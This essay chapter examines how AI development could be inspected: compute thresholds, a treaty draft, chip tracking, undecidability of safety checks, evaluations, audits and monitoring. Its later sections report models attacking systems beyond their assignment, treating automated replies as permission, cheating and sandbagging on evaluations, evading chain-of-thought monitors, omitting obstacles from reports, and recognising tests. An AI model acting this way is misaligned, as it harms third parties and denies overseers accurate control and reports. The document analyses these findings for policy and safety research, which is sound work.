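Hibbard pointed out that although chips are everywhere, few factories make them. The industry was then discussing a scheme called TCPA, which would have relied on chip manufacturers to build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed TCPA but proposed using the same method to enforce AI inspections. Every chip above a certain speed, which he put at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N, would detect when it was working in a large cluster on one tightly connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate.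 Governments could also ban open sales of these chips and supply them only to inspected server centres. He thought that chips of 10¹² operations per second would be plenty for the pictures and sound people need to process locally, and that heavy computing was moving to central sites anyway.

As for the designers, Hibbard expected that many people would know something about any project as ambitious as creating AI, and that some of them would turn others in because of bribes or disputes. He also wanted international treaties like those on weapons, and international bodies to coordinate inspection, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

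He also listed "wild cards" that could upset the plan. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine that performs 10³⁰ operations per second. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire AI geniuses to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Computing has become considerably cheaper and software more efficient since 2003, and either change would undermine a limit on computing speed.

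### The same number today

The H100, a chip made by Nvidia, is now the usual yardstick for AI computing. It performs 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That is about 1 percent short of Hibbard's limit. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but which developers can also use for training, the chip is about twice as fast and goes well over the limit. Hibbard did not say how precise an operation had to be, so it is unclear whether exceeding his limit takes one H100 or two.

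Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. A limit meant to exclude machines far more intelligent than people would therefore apply to a component that a small company can afford. The H100 is about a thousand times as fast as the chips Hibbard thought would be enough for home use. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in something like the large computing facility he linked to, which ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 1/25 the speed of one H100.

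Nobody regards a single H100 as a superhuman mind. Speed alone says little about what a machine can do, partly because a slow computer that runs for a year can do as much training as a fast one that runs for a week. Newer rules therefore mostly count the total number of operations in a training run, in FLOP. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a developer did this on 100,000 H100s, each working at 40 percent of its full speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another:

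5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

On sixteen H100s, the same run would take about a thousand years, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. Today, a developer who wants a model of that size needs a very large number of chips running for months, which is the best reason to think that inspectors can find such projects.

Some laws already contain compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws rely mainly on developers to calculate their own compute and report it, which does not help regulators find a developer who chooses not to report.

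### A treaty draft with chip limits

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that as SIAI had wanted governments to leave AI alone. Their treaty draft of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of artificial superintelligence. It sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
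- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into an existing model.
- A run of more than 10²² FLOP that stays below those limits needs a report in advance, including all the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s must stand in a facility that its government has declared.

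The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore do small experiments but would find a forbidden run impractical.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They settled on compute because inspectors can measure it.

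Yudkowsky now favours monitoring chips. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called on governments to track all sales of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and to cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. The treaty draft starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

This apparent reversal is consistent with his 2003 objection that officials cannot tell whether an AI design is safe, because a ban on large training runs does not require anyone to judge a machine's values. Inspectors only have to count chips and operations and check the methods used against an approved list.

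Hibbard thought a ban was impossible without halting technological progress, yet the draft uses many of his tools to enforce one. Scher and colleagues partly concede his point, since they would also restrict research into better training methods.

### Tracing chips

Under the treaty draft, each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

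New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print those processors, and two or three firms make most of the special memory. Hibbard's remark about factories is truer now than when he made it, though Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own supply chain.

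A register that starts at the factory misses every chip sold before it began. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, even if registered chips come to far outnumber them. If a register covered 99 percent of ten million H100s, for example, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the Grok 4 training run.

Chips could also report on themselves, as Hibbard suggested. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that would report how much computing it does, both to the company responsible for it and to an international agency. But a report is only useful if the chip's owner cannot tamper with it. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years, though weaker versions might take only months. The treaty draft cites this estimate,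 but in late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since. For now, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, which requires knowing where the chips are.

### Buildings and electricity

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips for the 145-day run would need about 70 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 58,000 American homes. Cooling and other equipment would add to that. The table shows this power use alongside how hard Scher and colleagues judge clusters of different sizes are to find.

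| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| Below 100 | Below 70 kilowatts | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Probably challenging |

Eleven kilowatts is about what a fast home charger for an electric car uses, so monitoring the power grid would do little to help enforce the lowest limit.

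*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends looking for larger sites in satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones that show heat, and in news reports and social media posts that might reveal construction. It also points out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so the firms that supply them have records too.

These signs can all draw attention to a building, but none shows what its computers are doing. A data centre that stores photographs also has a large roof, cooling equipment and a big electricity bill. Power readings taken close to the machines are more informative because they may show how heavily the chips are working, but someone has to enter the building to take them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats images and public information as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

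### Checking a data centre from the inside

Once inside, inspectors have to establish what the chips are used for. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference). An operator who claims only to run finished models could therefore agree to use slow cables, which inspectors could check. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or ask the operator to declare its computations and then repeat some of them to see whether the results match. If no method gives enough assurance, the treaty draft requires the operator to switch the chips off.

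Cameras would help show that nobody has removed a chip or tampered with the inspectors' equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that cameras are already standard in data centres, and suggests checks to make sure that nobody builds a data centre with a hidden room. The IAEA monitors nuclear facilities around the world on a comparable scale, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

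Inspectors can detect a large training run more easily than they can determine how people are using a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that claims about every use of a model are difficult to verify. Inspectors would need to be sure they had found every copy in use, and might need new chips or secure attachments to existing ones. Even then, someone would have to read or test what the model produced. Scher and colleagues want a halt soon partly because controlling training is no longer enough once a model that can do dangerous work exists.

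Secrecy is another obstacle because companies do not want foreign inspectors to read their code, and armed forces want it even less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests building AI data centres separately from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see as little as possible of anything else. The treaty draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive facilities in exchange for more automated checks. Governments would probably refuse to sign without some such concession, but a military facility is also a likely place for a government's secret project.

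### People who know

Staff can report what cameras can't record, such as a project's purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their proposal would restrict. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours whistleblowers and interviews because both have been used under earlier agreements and need no new technology. They would therefore be critical if governments had to start checking soon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that they could still work against a project that scattered its computers very widely, since it would probably need many accomplices.

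Hibbard also relied on informers, but the Manhattan Project, his own model for a government AI project, shows the limits of doing so. It employed well over 100,000 people, yet the American public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan in August 1945. Soviet intelligence, however, had informers inside it for years. When many people know a secret, a leak is likely, but it may go to a rival government rather than to an inspector.

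An informer must also recognise that something is wrong. An engineer who helps build an undeclared cluster may realise this, but one who trains an unsafe model at a registered site may believe that the model is safe. If AI systems take over more AI research, a project will also need fewer researchers, leaving fewer people who could report it.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The legal scholar McGinnis (2010) argued in *Accelerating AI* that AI would be far harder to police than nuclear weapons, which he thought international institutions already could not police. A nuclear bomb requires large facilities and relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to human-level AI, and people will probably discover more. He wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage" and was being done at institutions no richer than colleges. He concluded that a country would have trouble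 enforcing a ban even on its own residents, and that the United States should fund research into Friendly AI instead.

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, agreed with him about detection and thought he had overstated the resources needed. Scherer observed that the main technological dangers of the twentieth century came from factories, power stations and other large installations, so regulators could easily tell who was responsible and where they were. But anyone with a laptop can write AI software, and contributors to a project may live in different countries and never meet. One of Scherer's examples was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that users had changed more than 18,000 times by April 2015. Some of the people who changed it on a single day gave no indication of where they lived.

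The two disagreed about what to do. Scherer thought law could still reduce the risks without stifling innovation. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, he based this partly on the growing role of governments and large corporations in AI research.

Later developments have supported Scherer on that point. Somebody could still write the code for the largest models in a garage, but training one takes tens of thousands of expensive chips, a number only large companies and governments have. McGinnis wrote before this way of building AI became dominant, and his garage describes it poorly. His argument that there are many routes to AI has held up better. Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach might need far less computing, and that their treaty would fail if that approach succeeded.

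Nuclear inspectors have also missed a secret weapons programme, a failure that matters for AI. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared nuclear material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting. One of Iraq's main enrichment methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had given up this method soon after the Second World War, and few foreign experts expected anyone to revive it.

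The inspectors had done roughly what governments had asked, which was to check declarations. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections at undeclared places. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces and test the cloths for traces of nuclear material. The agency began to use more satellite images and other outside information, and to check whether everything it knew about a country was consistent.

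A register of AI chips without a search for unregistered ones would repeat the earlier mistake. To avoid this, the treaty draft combines the register with intelligence gathering, protection for whistleblowers and "challenge inspections" of suspect sites, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI inspectors would still lack an equivalent to one of the best tools that nuclear inspectors acquired after Iraq, which was testing dust for traces of nuclear material, because a finished training run leaves no such residue. They would have to detect the run while it was going on, or find records or a copy of the model afterwards.

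### How better algorithms shrink the target

Large clusters are easy to find, but the cluster a developer needs for a given result gets smaller over time. Scher and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that trend continued for five years, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 243 (3⁵). A result that takes 100,000 H100 chips 145 days today would then take about 412 H100s the same time.

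The threefold figure is an average over past years, and the true rate may be higher. The table applies two faster rates to the same run.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | H100s needed after five years | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 412 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 4-fold | 98 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

At the lowest of these rates, the project would shrink in about four years from a size that anyone can find to one that might go undetected. At the highest, a training run that now fills a huge data centre would fit on one chip five years from now. The change could also be sudden. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

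A regulator can lower the threshold to keep pace. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower it, and the treaty draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk. But each reduction brings more machines under inspection. Scher and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it morally undesirable to try. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as training, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

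The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling, but how much this matters depends on the danger. Better algorithms are also available to the largest projects, so a small hidden project that reaches today's level in five years will probably still be far behind the leaders. The biggest clusters therefore remain the natural place to look for an AI that could overpower everyone else. But a model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous even if others have better models. That danger depends on the model's absolute ability, which takes less computing to reach each year.

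### What chip inspectors cannot see

A search for large computing clusters will miss many of the people who use AI models, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Many of the models already above the treaty draft's training limit are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the parameters, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using them. They think it is feasible to prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the draft's separate limit on further training.

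The treaty draft also exempts training below 10²² FLOP because models this small have so far seemed innocuous, but it says this could change. Developers have found ways to get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer when it is used, and a limit on training does not count that computing.

The best-known AI companies are easy to find without satellite images because they announce their models, advertise for staff and apply for permission to build data centres. But an inspector could account for every chip such a company owns and verify the size of every training run without learning whether the resulting models were safe.

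Hibbard's sentence covered both tasks. Inspectors would use the speed limit to decide which machines to examine, and the requirement about human happiness to decide what to look for. Modern proposals have improved greatly on the speed limit. The treaty draft forbids the largest models but permits training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its technical body may pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but inspectors would first have to recognise them.

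## Whether inspectors can tell that a system is unsafe

Inspectors who find a large AI project still have to decide whether its system is dangerous. In a 2003 message to Hibbard, Yudkowsky denied that officials could do this by looking at the system's design. He imagined rules, perhaps "handed down from after the Singularity", simple enough for someone who did not understand intelligence to follow safely, but he thought such rules might be impossible.

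### The burden of proof

When Hibbard answered with his comparison to nuclear plants, he added that Americans doubted the plants' safety and had decided, through their political process, to stop building more. That remark is more relevant to AI than the comparison itself, because it shows that a public can refuse a technology without first proving it dangerous.

In his later messages, Hibbard turned the idea into a procedure that put the burden of proof on the designers. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews, and he wanted inspectors embedded in the design teams of any licensed projects outside the government. An official who could not understand a design would not approve it. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since an official's ignorance would block a project instead of letting it through. The procedure works only if officials notice when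 they have not understood something, and Yudkowsky thought that Congress, at least, could not notice this.

The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to judge whether a system is safe. Hibbard said he trusted only values grounded in human happiness, which his proposed rule required. Yudkowsky called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal" and wrote that he would prohibit it if he were given to passing regulations. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning, the reward-based training method his design used, would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence". Neither could name a test that would settle the matter, so inspectors could have reached opposite verdicts on the same machine depending on which man they agreed with.

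Nuclear regulators and the people they regulate also have disputes, but they rely on the same physics. Both sides can calculate how hot a reactor core will get if a pump fails and compare the answer with the temperature at which the fuel melts. AI has no such calculation, so if regulation required proof that a system is safe, it would be unclear what counts as proof.

Modern proposals have kept Hibbard's principle. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered requiring licences to release the most capable models, and possibly to develop them. They wanted the rules to cover any model that *could* have dangerous abilities, because nobody can reliably predict which models will have them. Developers would assess the risks before release and again if new information emerged afterwards, and outside experts would examine the model.

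### Why nobody can read a trained network

Engineers can work out much of what a reactor will do from its drawings. An inspector could also read the design of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The design is a fairly short program that sets out how layers of simple arithmetic connect. But a model that gives honest advice and a model that gives slanted advice can share the same program. They differ in their parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the model's answers score well. No engineer picks these numbers, and none of them stands for honesty on its own. An inspector with a full copy of the model can reproduce any calculation it makes and still not know what it will do in a situation that nobody has tried.

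Hibbard's rule would have run into the same difficulty. The program would have learned to recognise happiness from examples labelled by experts, so inspectors would again have had to check a set of learned numbers. His advice to look at an AI's values rather than its thoughts would help if a system stored its values separately, but in today's models, whatever serves as values is spread through the same parameters as everything else.

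Inspectors therefore have to rely on less direct methods:

- In a capability evaluation, testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see which ones it can do.
- In an alignment audit, investigators try to find out what the model tends to do and which aims it pursues. They may question it, put it in tempting situations or search its training data.
- Researchers can also study a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it while it works. A "probe", for example, is a simple statistical tool that learns which patterns go with deceptive answers and then looks for them elsewhere.
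- A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests AI models, began working on safety cases in 2024.

The safety case is closest to what Hibbard had in mind, because the developer can write the argument and the inspector can look for flaws in it. Its evidence comes from the other methods, so it cannot be much stronger than they are.

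### What computability theory rules out

One might hope for a general procedure that takes any AI system and reports whether it will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2021, argued that no such procedure can exist. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a checker that always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
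2. Take any harmless program and build a larger one around it. The larger program runs the harmless one in isolation and, if that ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. The larger program does harm if, and only if, the harmless one eventually finishes. By examining the larger program, the checker would therefore reveal whether the harmless one finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. So the checker cannot exist.

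A related result, Rice's theorem, covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that superintelligence is one such property, so people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, including programs built to defeat it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. The proof does not show that any particular system is impossible to check.

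Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of a "busy beaver", the very simple computer of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but some sizes can still be settled individually. In 2016 about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled, and in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. However, the winning machine had been known since 1989, and it took 35 years to prove that no other five-state machine could beat it. A language model, with billions of parameters, is far more complex than any of these machines.

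An inspector can avoid having to judge every system correctly by approving only those whose designers supply a proof of safety. A computer can always check a finished proof, so undecidability does not prevent this approach. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show that systems with such proofs exist, at least in theory. They argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but that designers can build provably aligned systems from a limited set of provably aligned operations. They conclude that safety should come from how people build a system rather than from a check afterwards.

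This policy will reject some safe systems, because some programs are safe although nobody can prove it. At present it would reject nearly every system of interest. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that formal verification, which means proving that software behaves as intended, works only for restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot stay within such restrictions, because it has to take in the state of the world. The designer would also need an exact definition of harm, which they assume for simplicity but nobody has.

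People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that this has mostly gone well. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. A regulator who wants to permit any modern AI has to accept evidence weaker than proof, so the value of inspection depends on how good that evidence is.

### What capability evaluations can establish

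Capability evaluations can show that a model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to. A model that fails may have had too little time or poor tools, or it may not have tried. AISI has reported that models appear more capable when testers give them more computing power during the test.

AISI's hardest hacking test shows how quickly such results go out of date. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Two did, even though the testers had planted no weakness for them to find. The models' goal was to take administrative control of the research part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened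 cyber range* (2026) put the model's median time at 15.4 hours and the cost at $168. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The result could overstate or understate the models' ability to break into a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and nobody was defending the network during the attacks. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A real company might therefore be harder to break into. But AISI regarded the results as a minimum, since a larger budget, better software around the models or a human guide could all improve their performance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI could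 reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

AISI's failed prediction is a problem for any regulator who hopes to predict which models need inspection. Even the people who built the test misjudged which models would pass it within the same year. The case supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that rules should cover models that merely could be dangerous.

Scores can also be wrong because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one the testers wanted to measure, so someone has to read the record of what it did.

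Safety cases also become harder to write as models become more capable. In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, in which a developer claims that a system is safe because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Nobody can make that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its developer has to argue that safeguards will block misuse, or that the model will not misuse its skills on its own initiative. The second argument requires evidence about what the model tends to do, which capability evaluations do not provide.

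### Audits in which the answer is known

Alignment audits are hard to evaluate because normally nobody knows what faults the model has. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a hidden fault, then asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all discovered the objective, using several methods, including studying the model's internal representations and searching the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the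 model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that inspectors can uncover a concealed aim and that access helps them. But the evidence comes from only one model, and the teams had reason to expect that something was wrong with it, so an inspector who suspected every system would have done well in this game.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) designed a game that penalized excessive suspicion. "Sandbagging" means hiding one's ability by deliberately doing badly. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching between languages, to attract suspicion.

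In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and access to the models' parameters, but could not train the models further. It classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models and declared only Cedar, a model that was sandbagging, fit for release. Probes had correctly flagged Cedar, but they had also wrongly flagged other models, so the team did not rely on them.

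In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It now caught Cedar, because Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct answer. But the team also withdrew its suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagging model, which it had correctly flagged before. The team's final score was two out of five.

Later analysis found that training on one correct example of the task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught Oak if it had had time to try this on the right task. They recommend that developers routinely train models this way before testing them, which may remove sandbagging even when nobody can tell which models were doing it. The method is less reliable for identifying sandbagging models, because harmless models sometimes improved too.

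The red team had deliberately trained the faults into the models, as a dishonest developer might. A fault that arises by accident could be easier to find, particularly if the model reasons about it in writing, or harder if the model adapts to the investigation. Taylor and colleagues also warn that they cannot estimate how often such audits succeed from one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

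*AuditBench* (2026) describes a larger collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, some of them trained not to admit to those behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that worked well on their own often did not help the agent much. It did best with tools that use other models to generate many different questions for the model under investigation, and less well with tools that look inside the network. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour had been implanted. The agent found it more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour, and extra training to resist discovery made it even harder to find.

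These results complicate the case for full access. Marks and colleagues' successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, whereas Taylor and colleagues' blue team had the parameters but not the training data. The data may therefore have been more useful than the parameters, although the games differed in too many other ways to be sure. Marks and colleagues also trained their model on invented documents, which the *AuditBench* results suggest makes a fault easier to find. Even with the parameters, an inspector still needs time, suitable tools and the judgement to know which tools to trust.

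### Two opposite verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Outside such games, inspectors examine models without planted faults. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model the most intelligent and aligned in the world, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model in the world'* (2026). It had some evidence of alignment from a test it had built based on a July incident, in which its agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra never went beyond the permitted target in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards did so 48 percent of the time.

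Before Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its assignment. AISI ran the test in a simulation that could not reach any live system and switched off the classifiers, separate programs meant to block cyberattacks. Astra completed a supply chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and the still older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

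A third comparison comes from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026), by the security company Socket, lists some of the serious flags Astra received there, including flags for bypassing a safeguard on a live product and using a password-like credential to read private messages.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
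|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the permitted target in a test based on the July incident | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 |
| AISI: completed an attack outside the assignment | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra was the safer of the two models in OpenAI's tests but much more dangerous in AISI's. All three results can be correct, because they describe different situations. In ordinary coding work, Astra received a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks, and someone who checked only that kind of work would have seen an improvement. The zero may also partly reflect that OpenAI already knew about the failure it was testing for and could correct it. AISI also used information from past incidents and found it valuable, but it said that searching for failures no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

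Astra's behaviour in AISI's test is also difficult to interpret. The model often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The instructions might explain some of these attacks, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope.

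Nine months earlier, in December 2025, AISI had reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy but no spontaneous harmful behaviour in any model it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (2025). That finding covers only the models and tests AISI had used by then.

AISI's examination revealed dangerous behaviour, so inspectors can learn something useful from a system they cannot read. OpenAI still released Astra, relying on safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test. AISI noted that these safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but added that isolation and monitoring might also be necessary and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

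Tests had a clearer effect on the next version. On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its result, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* (2026) connected the decision with the kind of behaviour that AISI had found. But the testers worked for OpenAI, and the company could have released the model anyway.

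OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the autumn. According to its system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the card, that similar scores are a bad sign because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

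### Models that recognise a test

One reason for that pessimism is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that during one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from about 2 percent to 20.6 percent. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

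Researchers usually detect that a model has recognised a test when the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Counts made this way miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it, so they may be too low. Better disguises for tests would help, but they are difficult to make. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

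AISI considered this the main limitation of its Astra result. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. Astra's 29.2 percent could therefore underestimate or overestimate what it would do outside a simulation. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI judged it possible that the model would attempt such attacks there too.

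Evaluation awareness makes a model's good behaviour weaker evidence that it is safe. It does not show that the model has hidden aims, since a safe model may also notice that a task looks artificial. But the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which behaves well while it waits, would need to know when it was safe to misbehave. Inspectors could once assume that a model could not tell, but they cannot assume this about recent models.

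Inspectors can also look for evidence in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers use automatic monitors to check this text for signs of bad intentions. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out simulated sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI emphasised that these findings came largely from tests with such instructions, and that it had found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

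These tests show what Astra can do when instructed to, but give little evidence about what it would choose to do. A developer whose safety case is that monitors would catch any misbehaviour needs the model to be unable to evade them, and OpenAI's own tests contradict that for Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. The developer can still argue that the model would not choose to evade the monitors, but the evidence for this comes partly from the same monitors. Mowshowitz thinks that monitoring a model's actions as well as its reasoning can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape for now, but he expects reading the reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters.

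### What a warning is worth

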